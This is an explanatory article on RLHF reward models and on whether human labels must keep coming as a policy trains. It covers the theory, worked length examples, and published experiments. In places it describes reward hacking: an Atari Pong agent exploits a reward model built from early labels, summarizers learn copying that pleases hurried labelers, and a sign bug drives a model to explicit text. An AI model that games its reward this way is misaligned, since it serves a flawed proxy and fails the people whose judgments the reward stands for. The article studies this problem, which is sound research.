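# Did learned reward models remove the need for continual human labeling?

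## What a reward model was meant to save

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. It suits tasks where nobody can write a formula for success but most people recognize it when they see it, such as summarizing a text faithfully or making a simulated robot do a backflip. The method became famous at the end of 2022, when OpenAI mentioned it in the announcement of ChatGPT, as Lambert (2026) recounts in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

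A reward model is a network trained on human comparisons to give each output a score meant to predict human preference. Another model can then train against those scores without a person judging every output. How much human labeling this removes depends on how long the scores stay reliable, because the outputs change as the model trains.

### Too many attempts to judge

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The policy (the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over outputs for a given prompt) produces an output and receives a number, the reward. The training algorithm then makes outputs with high rewards more likely. A video game supplies the reward automatically, but a person would have to score millions of attempts one at a time.

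Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, estimated that the amount of human feedback had to fall by several orders of magnitude before anyone could use it to train a modern system. They trained each of their Atari agents for 50 million time steps. At 15 steps a second, the speed of their clips, watching all of one agent's play would take more than 900 hours. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the approach to language models and trained on 2 million pairs of a prompt and a response. At ten seconds a pair, one reader would need over 5,500 hours to judge them all.

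### Comparisons, scores, training

The work begins with comparisons, also called labels, in which a person judges which of two or more outputs is best. In the 2017 experiments, a contractor watched two clips of one to two seconds each and either picked the better one or answered "tie" or "can't tell", taking three to five seconds on average. Ziegler and colleagues asked for the best of four texts, which spread the effort of reading the prompt over more candidates. Both groups preferred comparisons to absolute scores because people found it hard to score consistently.

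The next step turns these choices into a scoring function. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, which treats each choice as a noisy sign of two hidden strengths. For a prompt x and two outputs y₁ and y₂, with r(x,y) as the reward model's score, the probability that a person prefers y₁ is

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))] = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))

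where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 about 95%. The Elo ratings of chess players work similarly, with a gap in points standing for a chance of winning. Only the gap counts. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, so researchers fix the zero point by convention.

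Training then adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a chosen output y_c and a rejected output y_r, the loss to be lowered is

loss = −log σ(r(x,y_c) − r(x,y_r))

averaged over all the comparisons. If the network already scores the chosen output 1 point higher, the loss is 0.31. If it scores that output 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is stronger. The 2017 version summed predicted rewards over the steps of a clip and allowed a 10% chance that the labeler had answered at random. For text, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, started from a language model that could already summarize and added a final layer that yields one number for the whole summary. The loss contains only outputs that somebody compared; the network's scores for anything else are extrapolation.

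Last, the policy trains by reinforcement learning, with the reward model in the place of the game score. Work on language models adds a penalty, so that the policy maximizes

R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy produces y in answer to x, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model. The logarithm of their ratio is zero when the two are equal and rises as the policy favors y more than the starting model did. An output that has become ten times as likely has a log ratio of 2.3, so with β = 0.1 its reward falls by 0.23 points. Averaged over the policy's own outputs, the log ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures in nats how far the policy has moved from the starting model. A larger β keeps the policy closer to that model and leaves less room to increase the score. Christiano and colleagues used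 no such term; their agents started from random networks and had no earlier skill to protect.

According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty serves two purposes. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps outputs from straying too far from those the reward model was trained on. (In Ziegler and colleagues' tasks on writing style, the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic, because labelers judged only the style.) The second purpose affects how much labeling is needed. A reward model faces distribution shift when it scores outputs unlike its training data, and developers can limit the shift by keeping the policy close to the labeled outputs or by collecting labels on its new outputs. The penalty does the first without taking any human time, but it also limits the change in the policy that training is meant to produce.

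### The 2017 figures

Christiano and colleagues claimed that their agents learned from human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions with the environment. In the Atari experiments, a run used 5,500 comparisons, each between two clips of 25 steps, so people saw at most 275,000 of the 50 million steps, or 0.55%. They also claimed to reduce human interaction by roughly three orders of magnitude. The reduction depends on the unit used to measure it. An Atari agent played about 180 steps for each step a person saw, and about 9,000 for each judgment a person made.

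Providing 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, while renting the machine that trained the agent cost about $25 for a day. Because these costs were so close, the paper argued that reducing the number of labels further was already bringing diminishing returns.

The labels helped more on some tasks than others. On the simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 labels performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. The seven Atari games were harder, though agents still showed substantial learning on most of them. On Enduro, a driving game, human feedback outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning because labelers rewarded any progress toward passing another car. On Q*bert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch.

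Human labels for language models cost far more than those for Atari, which worked out at 0.7 cents each and took only a glance at two short clips by someone with no special knowledge. Lambert puts a single human preference label for a language model in 2026 at $1 or more, sometimes above $10. Even at $1 each, the 60,000 comparisons that Ziegler and colleagues used for summarization would cost $60,000. Lambert estimates that AI feedback, meaning comparisons or scores that a model supplies in place of a human, costs less than a cent per item, about the same as a human label for Atari in 2017.

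### Why alignment researchers counted the cost

For researchers who hoped to make AI systems safe with ordinary machine-learning methods, the cost of human labeling mattered for safety as well as convenience. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) asked how to create agents that behave as their users intend, and proposed to learn those intentions as a reward model and train the agent on it. They required any solution to be economical, because developers would have an incentive to build unaligned agents if aligned ones cost more to train or performed worse. On this view, every hour of human judgment makes the safer product more expensive. Christiano and colleagues had ended their paper with the similar hope that learning from preferences would become no harder than learning from a programmed reward, so that powerful systems could serve "complex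 human values rather than low-complexity goals".

Leike and colleagues left open whether the added cost of human labeling could be made low enough. They wrote that one could learn the correct reward function given unlimited data from the right distribution and a large enough network, but they did not know how close one could come on a realistic budget. They estimated that annotating every film over 40 minutes long on the Internet Movie Database, some 500,000 hours of video, would cost about $50 million. They also worried that adversarial training, one remedy for a reward model's errors, would be too expensive. It involves searching for outputs that fool the reward model and adding people's corrections to its data, which might require more labels than anyone could afford.

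Reward models were meant to reduce the number of labels people had to pay for, but labeling was still expected to continue. In the proposed scheme, the reward model and the agent train at the same time, and the user gives feedback throughout. One reason for this was that agents in early experiments had exploited reward models that no longer received corrections. This is called overoptimization, where further training raises the reward model's score while quality by the true standard falls. The agent was also meant to help decide when feedback was needed, for instance by flagging cases where the reward model was uncertain, since timely feedback could otherwise be prohibitively expensive.

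### Three separate claims

Talk of reward models "replacing" human labelers runs together three claims that need different evidence:

- a reward model cuts the number of human labels per training episode;
- one round of labels, collected before the policy trains, is enough;
- where later rounds are necessary, humans have to supply them.

Of the three claims, the 2017 reduction in labeling establishes only the one about labels per episode. On Atari, people compared 500 pairs of clips from an untrained policy at the start, then labeled more as the agent learned. The schedule was designed to halve the rate of labeling after the first 5 million frames and keep lowering it. It was meant to balance having a good reward model early against adapting it as the agent met new situations. The team also trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that judgments of recent behavior would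 carry enough weight. The figure of under 1% is the total for labeling that went on throughout training. It does not show that people could have stopped after the first 500 comparisons, and when the same team tried using early labels alone, the agents did poorly.

The experiments also don't settle who must do the labeling, although some of them used no people. Christiano and colleagues built a synthetic labeler that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. On most Atari games its labels worked as well as human ones or slightly better, and human labels often did about as well as 40% fewer synthetic ones. So the method does not require a human labeler. But the synthetic labeler took its answers from the game's score, and anyone who has such a score doesn't need a reward model. Because this labeler was always right, its results don't show whether a model that only imitates human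 judgment could take over the later labeling.

### When the labels arrive

Developers can time the labeling in three ways. In one-time collection, people make all the comparisons before the policy trains, and the reward model then stays fixed. In batched collection, rounds of labeling alternate with rounds of training. In continuous collection, people label while the policy trains, and developers retrain the reward model as new labels arrive.

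Continuous collection adds coordination work that the price per label leaves out, because labeling and training have to keep pace with each other. Ziegler and colleagues set a target number of labels for each training episode, paused the run whenever the labelers fell behind, and kept at least 1,000 requests waiting so that nobody ran out of work. They retrained the reward model 19 times after the first fit. Christiano and colleagues had trouble with contractors who worked at uneven rates, which could leave labels bunched in narrow parts of a game. One-time collection avoids these difficulties, and Ziegler and colleagues reported that it made training much less complex.

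The usual names for these arrangements are unreliable. Researchers say "online" and "offline", and the words have changed meaning from paper to paper.

| Work | Word | What happens | Who labels during or between training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | online | labels arrive throughout training (continuous) | people |
| Ziegler and colleagues | online | labels on the current policy's texts arrive during training (continuous) | people |
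| Ziegler and colleagues | offline | all labels concern the original model's texts (one-time) | nobody |
| Stiennon and colleagues | offline | large batches of labels alternate with retraining (batched) | people |
| Lambert, on later methods | online | the current policy writes new outputs during training | often a model |

Stiennon and colleagues went back to their labelers repeatedly, so "offline" in their paper does not mean a single batch of labels. The term "online" in recent work is as easy to misread, because it need not involve new human labels. Lambert describes online variants of direct preference optimization, a method that trains the policy on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. The current policy writes new outputs during training, and in one variant a reward model judges them, so a paper can report a gain from online training when no person labeled anything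 after the start.

Comparing such results requires distinguishing fresh samples, which are new outputs from the current policy, from fresh labels, which are new judgments of those outputs. Generating fresh samples takes only computing time. Fresh labels may come from people or from a model, but labels from the original, unchanged reward model add no human judgment beyond what was already in the first batch.

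## Theory: why a reward model goes out of date as the policy changes

If the first batch of comparisons taught a reward model everything it would ever need, training could continue on new samples and the original scores, with no more labeling. The first batch can fall short even when it is very large and the labelers are careful, as an invented example with a single number to learn shows.

### A reward model that can only fit a straight line

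Suppose the quality of a text depends only on its length, and a text of l words has true quality

q(l) = l − l²/100

Extra words improve a text up to 50 words and make it worse after that. The starting policy writes texts of about 20 words, nearly all between 10 and 30. Labelers compare pairs of these texts, and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with q as the hidden strength. The reward model can only fit a straight line in the length l, r(l) = s·l, so the slope s is its only learned parameter.

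True quality rises from 9 at 10 words to 21 at 30 words, a gain of 12 points over 20 words, so a linear reward model trained on these comparisons learns a slope of about +0.6 points per word. Within that range it predicts labelers' choices well. For example, it correctly predicts that they prefer a 21-word text to a 19-word text 77% of the time. But its reward keeps rising with length, so a policy trained on it lengthens its texts without limit.

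| Length in words | True quality | True slope | Score from the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | +0.6 | 12 |
| 50 | 25 | 0 | 30 |
| 80 | 16 | −0.6 | 48 |
| 100 | 0 | −1.0 | 60 |

As texts lengthen from 20 to 80 words, the score rises by 36 points, while true quality climbs to 25 and then falls back to 16. This is overoptimization, and researchers have since measured the same rise and fall with real reward models. Comparisons among texts of 70 to 90 words would reveal the problem, because quality falls from 21 to 9 across that range. A line fitted there has a slope of about −0.6, so training on it would move the policy back toward shorter texts.

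The KL penalty can stop the policy earlier, but a line fitted to the old comparisons isn't enough to choose the penalty's strength, β. If the starting lengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 words, the policy that maximizes the penalized reward keeps the same spread and moves its average length by 25s/β words, where s is the slope of the line. With β = 0.5, the average moves from 20 words to 50, which is the best length. With β = 0.25, it moves to 80. The reward model scores the 80-word texts higher, so somebody has to judge the longer texts to find out that β = 0.5 was the better choice.

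### Too few labels, or labels from the wrong place

A fitted slope can be wrong because there were too few labels. With 50 comparisons of the original texts, chance could easily produce a slope of +0.5 or +0.8, and more such comparisons would bring the estimate closer to +0.6. At 80 words, however, the slope is wrong because the labels came from shorter texts. A million more comparisons of texts between 10 and 30 words would make the +0.6 more precise, but it would be just as wrong for the texts the policy now writes. Fifty comparisons of texts near 80 words would almost certainly give the right sign for the slope at that length.

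Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, put this in general terms. Their argument concerns a misspecified reward model, meaning one that cannot reproduce human preferences exactly under any setting of its parameters, just as no straight line can match the curve above. Call the starting policy π₁ and the policy after some training πᵢ. Let Lᵢ(θ) be the average loss of a reward model with parameters θ on comparisons of πᵢ's outputs. Unlimited labels on the starting policy's outputs lead to θ°, the parameters that minimize L₁. Scoring the current policy's outputs calls for θ*, the parameters that minimize Lᵢ. Since θ* is the minimum,

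Lᵢ(θ°) ≥ Lᵢ(θ*)

and the two sides are typically equal only at the first update, when πᵢ is still π₁. In the example, θ° is a slope of +0.6, while θ* at 80 words is −0.6. Every later update relies on the wrong parameters, so training may never reach the best policy even with unlimited initial labels and unlimited training time.

The argument shows only that training can miss the best policy, since a misspecified reward model may still rank outputs well enough to reach it. The argument also assumes that the reward model is misspecified. If some setting of its parameters matched human preferences everywhere, training on unlimited labels of varied outputs would find that setting, and the reward model would remain correct however the policy changed.

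Real reward models are probably misspecified to some degree, but their accuracy doesn't show how much. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) points out that reward models predict human choices only about 70% of the time, and suggests that the Bradley-Terry model fits people poorly. But people also agree with one another only about 70% of the time, as *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) notes, and even a perfect reward model could not predict such noisy choices every time.

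### Reweighting the old comparisons

The direct cure is to collect comparisons of the current policy's outputs. Ackermann and colleagues wanted to avoid that cost, so they kept the old comparisons and changed how much each one counts. When they retrain the reward model, a comparison between a chosen output y_c and a rejected output y_r gets the weight

w = [πᵢ(y_c|x) · πᵢ(y_r|x)] / [π₁(y_c|x) · π₁(y_r|x)]

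Importance weighting scales the loss on each old comparison by how much more or less likely its two outputs have become since the start. If both have become twice as likely, the comparison counts four times as much. On average, the weighted loss on old comparisons equals the ordinary loss on comparisons of the current policy's outputs, so with enough data, training finds θ* without new labels.

How much data is enough depends on the largest weight, W. The paper proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the retrained parameters θ̃ satisfy

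Lᵢ(θ̃) − Lᵢ(θ*) ≤ 4W·R + W·C·√[(2/N) ln(2/δ)]

where N is the number of comparisons, C is the largest possible loss on one comparison, and R measures how flexible the reward model is and shrinks as N grows. If W becomes ten times larger, keeping the last term the same takes a hundred times as many comparisons. Even a perfect correction guarantees only a better reward model on the current outputs. It doesn't guarantee that training reaches the best policy.

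The paper first tests the method on a small problem in which the policy picks a point in a plane, the true reward has many peaks, and the reward model is a tiny network with four hidden units. With an uncorrected reward model, the true reward rises and then falls. When the reward model is retrained every 200,000 samples, the policy comes close to the best result in three stages.

For language models, the team retrained the reward model after every 100,000 samples and made another change at the same time. They measured the KL penalty from the policy at the start of each stage instead of from the original model. No people took part. A large reward model served as the gold reward, the experiment's true standard, and labeled 278,496 pairs of outputs. It also judged how often the trained model's answer beat a reference answer from the dataset:

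| Model and task | Ordinary training | Corrected, three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The top row averages three runs, and every other row comes from a single run. When GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, supplied both the labels and the verdicts for Pythia 1B, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

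The gains on summaries are large, but reweighting may account for little of them. True importance weights vary so much that the team limited each ratio to 10 and then raised it to the power 0.001. By that formula, no comparison can count for more than about 1.002 times its ordinary weight. In a further test with one run per method, ordinary training won 59.6% of the time. Keeping the original reward model and changing only the reference point of the KL penalty raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three, so about two-thirds of the three-stage gain came from letting the policy move further, one stage at a time. Weakening the ordinary penalty also helped, but less than the full method. Strengthening the weights by increasing the power to as much as 0.03 gave no steady improvement.

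Reweighting also has a limit that better tuning can't remove. If we reweight the original comparisons to match the policy that now writes 80-word texts, nearly all the weight goes to the longest texts in the old data, at about 30 words, where the true slope is +0.4. The corrected reward model still favors longer texts because nobody compared texts on the downward side of the curve.

In theory, language models meet the condition for importance weighting because they give every possible text a probability above zero, but a finite sample can still miss the outputs that the trained model favors. Ye and colleagues cite an Anthropic training run in which outputs became, on average, more than e²⁵ times as likely as under the starting model. Together, all outputs with a ratio that high make up less than one in 72 billion of the starting model's samples. A few hundred thousand labeled pairs from that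 model would almost certainly include none of them, and weighting the existing pairs can't supply the missing comparisons.

### What new comparisons buy

Xiong and colleagues studied new comparisons under the more favorable assumption that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and output, so the reward model only has to learn the weights. This rules out misspecification, but coverage is still a problem when the old comparisons leave some weights uncertain and the rewards of the new outputs depend on those weights.

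If the reward model in the example can fit a curve, r(l) = a·l + b·l², it can represent true quality exactly. In the original texts, the slope of true quality falls from +0.8 at 10 words to +0.4 at 30, so the reward model could in principle learn from these texts alone that quality peaks at 50 words. But if by chance it estimates half the true curvature, it places the peak at 80 words. This mistake is hard to detect in the old comparisons. Labelers prefer a 31-word text to a 29-word one 69% of the time, while the mistaken curve predicts 73%, and it takes around 500 comparisons of such pairs to tell these rates apart. Between texts of 79 and 81 words, labelers pick the longer one 23% of the time while the mistaken curve predicts 50%, so about a dozen comparisons would expose the error.

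The theory measures this kind of uncertainty for any number of features. For each comparison, let z be the difference between the features of the two outputs, and let

Σ = λI + (sum of z·zᵀ over all comparisons)

where λ is a small positive constant. The uncertainty about a new difference v is then √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v). It is small when labelers have compared many pairs that differ in the same way, and large when they have compared few.

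When the batch of labels is fixed, Xiong and colleagues recommend pessimism, which means subtracting an allowance for uncertainty from the reward model's scores. They prove that the resulting policy falls short of the best one by at most a multiple of the uncertainty about how the best policy's outputs differ from a reference policy's. One-time collection can therefore work without covering every possible text, but the labels must cover the difference between the reference policy and the best one, and developers don't know the best policy when they collect the labels.

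If the initial data already has good coverage, new comparisons between the current policy and the reference policy can only reduce the uncertainty. The paper argues that the reduction should be large, because the current policy gets closer to the best one each round. It does not prove this, since its proven rate ignores the coverage that new data adds.

New comparisons make the clearest difference when the initial data has poor coverage. In each round, one output in every pair comes from the current best policy. The other comes from a policy chosen to differ from it in the ways the reward model is least certain about, without straying too far. Some policy along the way then comes within ε of the best after a total of about

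d² / (γ²ε²)

comparisons, leaving out logarithmic factors. Here γ depends on how large the feature weights can be, and is smaller when preferences can be more lopsided. Halving the permitted shortfall takes four times as many labels. For neural networks nobody can compute the uncertainty exactly, so practical versions use substitutes, such as pairing an ordinary response with the best of several.

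This result also gives a reason to expect that labeling could end. Every comparison in an uncertain direction reduces the uncertainty there, so a reward model with d features can be badly wrong only a limited number of times. In the example, once the model has learned a and b, it is right at every length. A model restricted to a straight line can't be right at every length, so it needs a new slope whenever the policy moves. Labeling could therefore eventually stop if large reward models behave like the curve, but would have to resume with each policy change if they behave like the line. The proofs assume one case or the other, so they don't show which one describes large reward models.

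### Whether a model of pairs lasts longer

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) argues that much of the problem comes from giving each output a single score. It proposes a preference model, which takes two responses to a prompt and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one to the other. The policy is then trained toward a Nash equilibrium, which in this setting is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

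A reward model's score summarizes how an output compares with its rivals, so it can change when the rivals change. Suppose people prefer A to B two-thirds of the time, B to C two-thirds of the time, and C to A two-thirds of the time. A population can have such circular preferences even if each person in it is consistent. The fitted reward model scores A highest if the policy that produced the data mostly wrote A and B, but B highest if it mostly wrote B and C. Given unlimited data and enough flexibility, a preference model instead learns the probability for each pair in the data, which depends only on the people judging and not on how often the policy wrote each response.

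The paper concludes that in projects that label in rounds, developers have to relearn a reward model as the outputs change, but can keep a preference model and add new data to it. They still collect new labels for the preference model, though each round builds on the last.

The claim is weaker for models that people can train in practice. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that with limited data or an approximate model, predictions are better where the data is denser. They also add a KL penalty to their method, partly because a preference model may be more accurate near the policy that supplied its data. In the length example, a preference model trained on texts of 10 to 30 words has no training pairs near 80 words. Its prediction for such a pair therefore depends on which policy supplied the training data, even though the correct answer does not.

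Ye and colleagues found some evidence that preference models can generalize better than reward models to kinds of questions that are scarce in the training data. They trained a preference model and a reward model from the same starting model on the same data, then tested both on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. On reasoning questions, which were scarce in the training data, the preference model scored 94.8% and the reward model 87.8% when both were based on LLaMA3-8B. With the smaller Gemma-2B, they scored 80.7% and 74.2%. On the other categories, the two models were within about two points of each other. The test didn't measure how well either model holds up during training as a policy moves away from the data.

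The same paper's theory shows that coverage still matters without any scores. If the model can represent the true preference function, the shortfall from a fixed batch of n comparisons grows with √(K/n), where K compares the model's squared error on pairs that involve the best policy with its squared error on pairs in the data. If K is a hundred times larger, the same guarantee requires a hundred times as many labels. K is likely to be very large for language models. The KL divergence between the 7-billion-parameter and 2-billion-parameter models from Google's Gemma family averaged 456.4 nats over 15,000 prompts, so data generated by one covers the other very thinly.

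Ye and colleagues therefore retrained their preference model over three rounds, using labels from a separate model. The resulting policy won 17.67% of comparisons with a GPT-4 model on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, compared with 9.36% for a policy trained on one fixed batch. The later rounds also used extra judgments to pick the best of four responses, so the gain can't be attributed to fresh outputs alone.

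### How often to relabel

Theory that favors collecting fresh comparisons doesn't establish how often to collect them. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) warn that developers who relabel too often waste information in the labels they already have, while those who relabel too rarely let the policy move to outputs that the reward model scores unreliably.

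Both mistakes appear in the straight-line example if each round fits a new slope to fresh labels and measures the KL penalty from the current policy. With β = 0.25, the policy goes from 20 words to 80. The new slope is −0.6, so the policy returns to 20 and keeps alternating between the two lengths, even though every round of labels is accurate for the texts that labelers saw. With β = 1, it goes from 20 words to 35, 42.5 and 46.25, and true quality rises by 6.75, 1.7 and 0.4 points. With β = 10, it moves only 1.5 words before the next round, which costs as much as any other but adds little information because the slope changes only from 0.60 to 0.57.

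Casper and colleagues also warn that a policy whose outputs vary little produces uninformative comparisons. If every text has 80 words, labelers can't compare lengths, so their choices can't help estimate the slope. Reinforcement learning tends to narrow a policy's outputs, so new samples can be least useful when the reward model most needs correcting. Xiong and colleagues describe ways to restore some contrast, such as pairing outputs from different stages of training or sampling one output in each pair with more randomness.

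### Outputs, prompts and standards

So far only the outputs have changed. The probability that a particular comparison enters the data, with y₁ chosen over y₂, has three parts:

P(x) · π(y₁|x) π(y₂|x) · P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x)

The terms stand for which prompts come up, which outputs the policy produces, and how labelers choose. A reward model can go out of date when any of these changes. Ackermann and colleagues' weight contains only the policy's probabilities because the other terms cancel if prompts and labelers stay the same.

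Prompts shift when, for example, users of a summarizer start asking for help with code. Training the policy longer on the old prompts won't show how well the reward model works on the new ones. Xiong and colleagues tested policies on unfamiliar prompts and compared their average gold reward with that on familiar ones. The reward was 0.44 points lower on unfamiliar prompts for a policy trained on one batch of labels, and 0.21 lower for a policy trained partly on fresh labels. But it fell only 0.18 for a policy trained on new samples scored by a fixed reward model, so the test is no evidence that fresh labels made the difference. The drops also reflect how hard the new prompts were, since the starting model's reward fell 0.48.

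A shift in labelers' standards is different because it makes old labels wrong even for old outputs. A company might hire new labelers, change its instructions, or find that readers have grown tired of long answers. If true quality in the example became l − l²/60, the best length would fall from 50 words to 30, and the slope among the original texts would drop from +0.6 to about +0.33. Reweighting can't correct this. Neither can a preference model, because its target is the choice of a randomly drawn person, which changes as the people change. The old reward model would score even fresh samples by the old standard. Developers could write down the new standard and have a model apply it, but someone would first have to notice that people now judge differently.

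## Experiments on when labels are collected

Researchers can test whether early labels are enough by training two policies on the same number of labels and changing only the time at which the labels are collected. Each continuously labeled run needs new judgments of its own outputs, so repeating the test with human labelers is expensive, and researchers have often used single runs or simulated labelers instead.

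### Early labels only, in robotics and Atari

Christiano and colleagues ran this test as an ablation, which removes one part of a method to see what it contributes. In their usual robotics runs, they collected a quarter of the comparisons from the untrained policy and the rest during training, at a decreasing rate. The ablated version used only comparisons from the beginning. The robotics results average five runs with 700 labels each, and the Atari results average three runs with 5,500 labels each, although the early-only Atari runs seem to have had 5,000. A synthetic labeler generated every label from the task's true reward, so careless labeling can't explain the early-only agents' poor results.

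The clearest failure came in Pong, where each player tries to knock a ball past the other's paddle. With only early labels, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots. The paper attributes this to the reward model capturing only part of the true reward, because the situations the agent meets change as it learns.

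This could happen in Pong because an untrained player misses most balls and hardly ever wins a point, so early clips contain plenty of evidence that missing is bad and very little that scoring is good. An agent that returns every ball then maximizes the learned reward and has no incentive to try a winning shot. Later labels can supply the missing evidence, because an agent that reliably returns the ball will sometimes win a point, and the labeler will prefer those clips.

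When the labels were spread over training, 3,300 were enough for the Pong agent to perform nearly as well as one trained on the real score, so a shortage of labels doesn't explain the failure. Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback must in general be "intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically".

That conclusion is broader than the experiment supports. The Atari agents started from random play and had no KL penalty to keep them near their starting policy, so their final behavior was about as far from their initial behavior as a policy can get. A language model that can already write a passable summary starts much closer to its goal.

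### Style and summaries

Ziegler and colleagues made the comparison using human labelers and a 774-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2. In two style tasks, the model continued a book excerpt by 24 tokens (words or pieces of words). Labelers chose the most "positive and happy" continuation in one task and the most "vividly descriptive" in the other. In two summarization tasks, the model used up to 75 tokens to summarize a Reddit post (from the TL;DR dataset) in one task and a news article (from the CNN/Daily Mail dataset) in the other.

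For each task, the team trained one policy on labels collected once and another on labels collected continuously. They then compared the two policies on 1,024 excerpts, posts or articles, with three labelers voting on each.

| Task | Labels per policy | Preferred continuous | Preferred one-time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Vivid description | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
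| TL;DR summaries | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

On the style tasks, neither the timing of label collection nor the number of early labels made a visible difference. Policies trained with 5,000 labels collected at the start won 48% and 47% of comparisons against policies trained with 20,000. The reward model had apparently learned all it needed for these tasks from the first few thousand labels. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that this is because language models have already learned a good deal about sentiment before labeling begins, and need only a few examples to classify it.

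On both summarization datasets, labelers preferred the policy trained with continual labeling to the one trained on labels collected once, which often wrote inaccurate summaries. The size of the advantage is less certain because the TL;DR figure is 71% in the paper's introduction but 64% in its results table, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

Chance in the choice of test articles could shift these percentages by about three points. Differences between training runs are a bigger worry, because the team could not afford to repeat runs with human labelers. They raise this concern about ROUGE, an automatic score that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. On CNN/Daily Mail, the continuously labeled policy averaged 28.7 and the one-time policy 25.6, but the team says this gap may be "largely noise". On TL;DR the scores were nearly equal, at 11.2 and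 11.1.

Other results in the paper suggest how large the noise could be. On CNN/Daily Mail, a continuously labeled policy scored higher with 15,000 labels (29.6) than with 60,000. On TL;DR, human judges preferred the policy with 30,000 labels to the one with 60,000 by 60% to 40%. Halving the labels should not improve a policy, so luck in training can presumably produce a 60–40 result alone, and 64–36 is not much more lopsided. However, the results on the two datasets are in the same direction, which makes luck a less likely explanation for both.

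The experiment may also have been unfair to one-time collection, whose main practical advantage is that it leaves time to check the labels before training begins. But the team had expected to need continuous collection, so they had asked for fast turnaround on all the labels, including those for the one-time runs.

### Why fresh labels didn't stop the copying

The continuously labeled summarizers learned mostly to copy. They copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on TL;DR and 98% of the time on CNN/Daily Mail, but they did so selectively, skipping opening remarks such as "hello". Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the TL;DR posts and 84% of the CNN/Daily Mail articles.

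Copying helps accuracy, since a sentence taken from an article usually remains true. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, 26 and 29 of the copying models' summaries were accurate, compared with 6 of the original model's on each dataset. The researchers had instructed labelers to penalize inaccuracy, without mentioning copying. The original model copied occasionally, and those summaries tended to be accurate, so training reinforced copying.

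But accuracy doesn't explain why labelers disliked the human-written summaries so much. They preferred a baseline that copies the first three sentences of the text to the human-written summaries 97% of the time on TL;DR and 89% on CNN/Daily Mail. They even preferred it to the trained policies, by 55–45 and 60–40. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that many labelers were checking mainly for copied sentences, because this is a much faster way to confirm accuracy than reading closely.

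The agreement rates fit this suspicion. When choosing the best of four TL;DR summaries, two labelers agreed 46% of the time and two researchers 61%, but a labeler and a researcher agreed only 38% of the time. So the labelers had something in common that the researchers didn't share, although the margins of error are wide enough that the difference could be small.

Asking labelers again doesn't help if they take this shortcut. In each new round, they saw more copied sentences and preferred them again, so the retrained reward model learned the preference more firmly. The reward model predicted the labelers' choices well, but those choices were a poor guide to what the researchers wanted, and no schedule for collecting labels would have changed that.

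Continuous collection probably made poor labels harder to spot. The labeling company tested its workers with hidden questions about the original model's texts. As the policy changed, its texts no longer resembled those in the test questions, so workers could in principle tell when they were being tested. The researchers concluded that poor data quality was limiting their results and that continuous collection had made the quality worse, which was one reason OpenAI stopped collecting labels continuously.

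Another mishap shows how little control labelers had over training. A coding error reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so training kept the policy's English fluent but rewarded the text labelers liked least. Labelers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote only that. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only when training had finished. They later suggested giving every labeler a way to stop a run.

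### Anthropic's equal-sized test

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested labels collected later on a much larger chat model, with 52 billion parameters. Their employer, the AI company Anthropic, was updating its models about once a week with new human comparisons. The team had found that its reward models were least reliable for high-scoring responses, and attributed this to a lack of such responses in the data. Policies already trained against a reward model could produce them.

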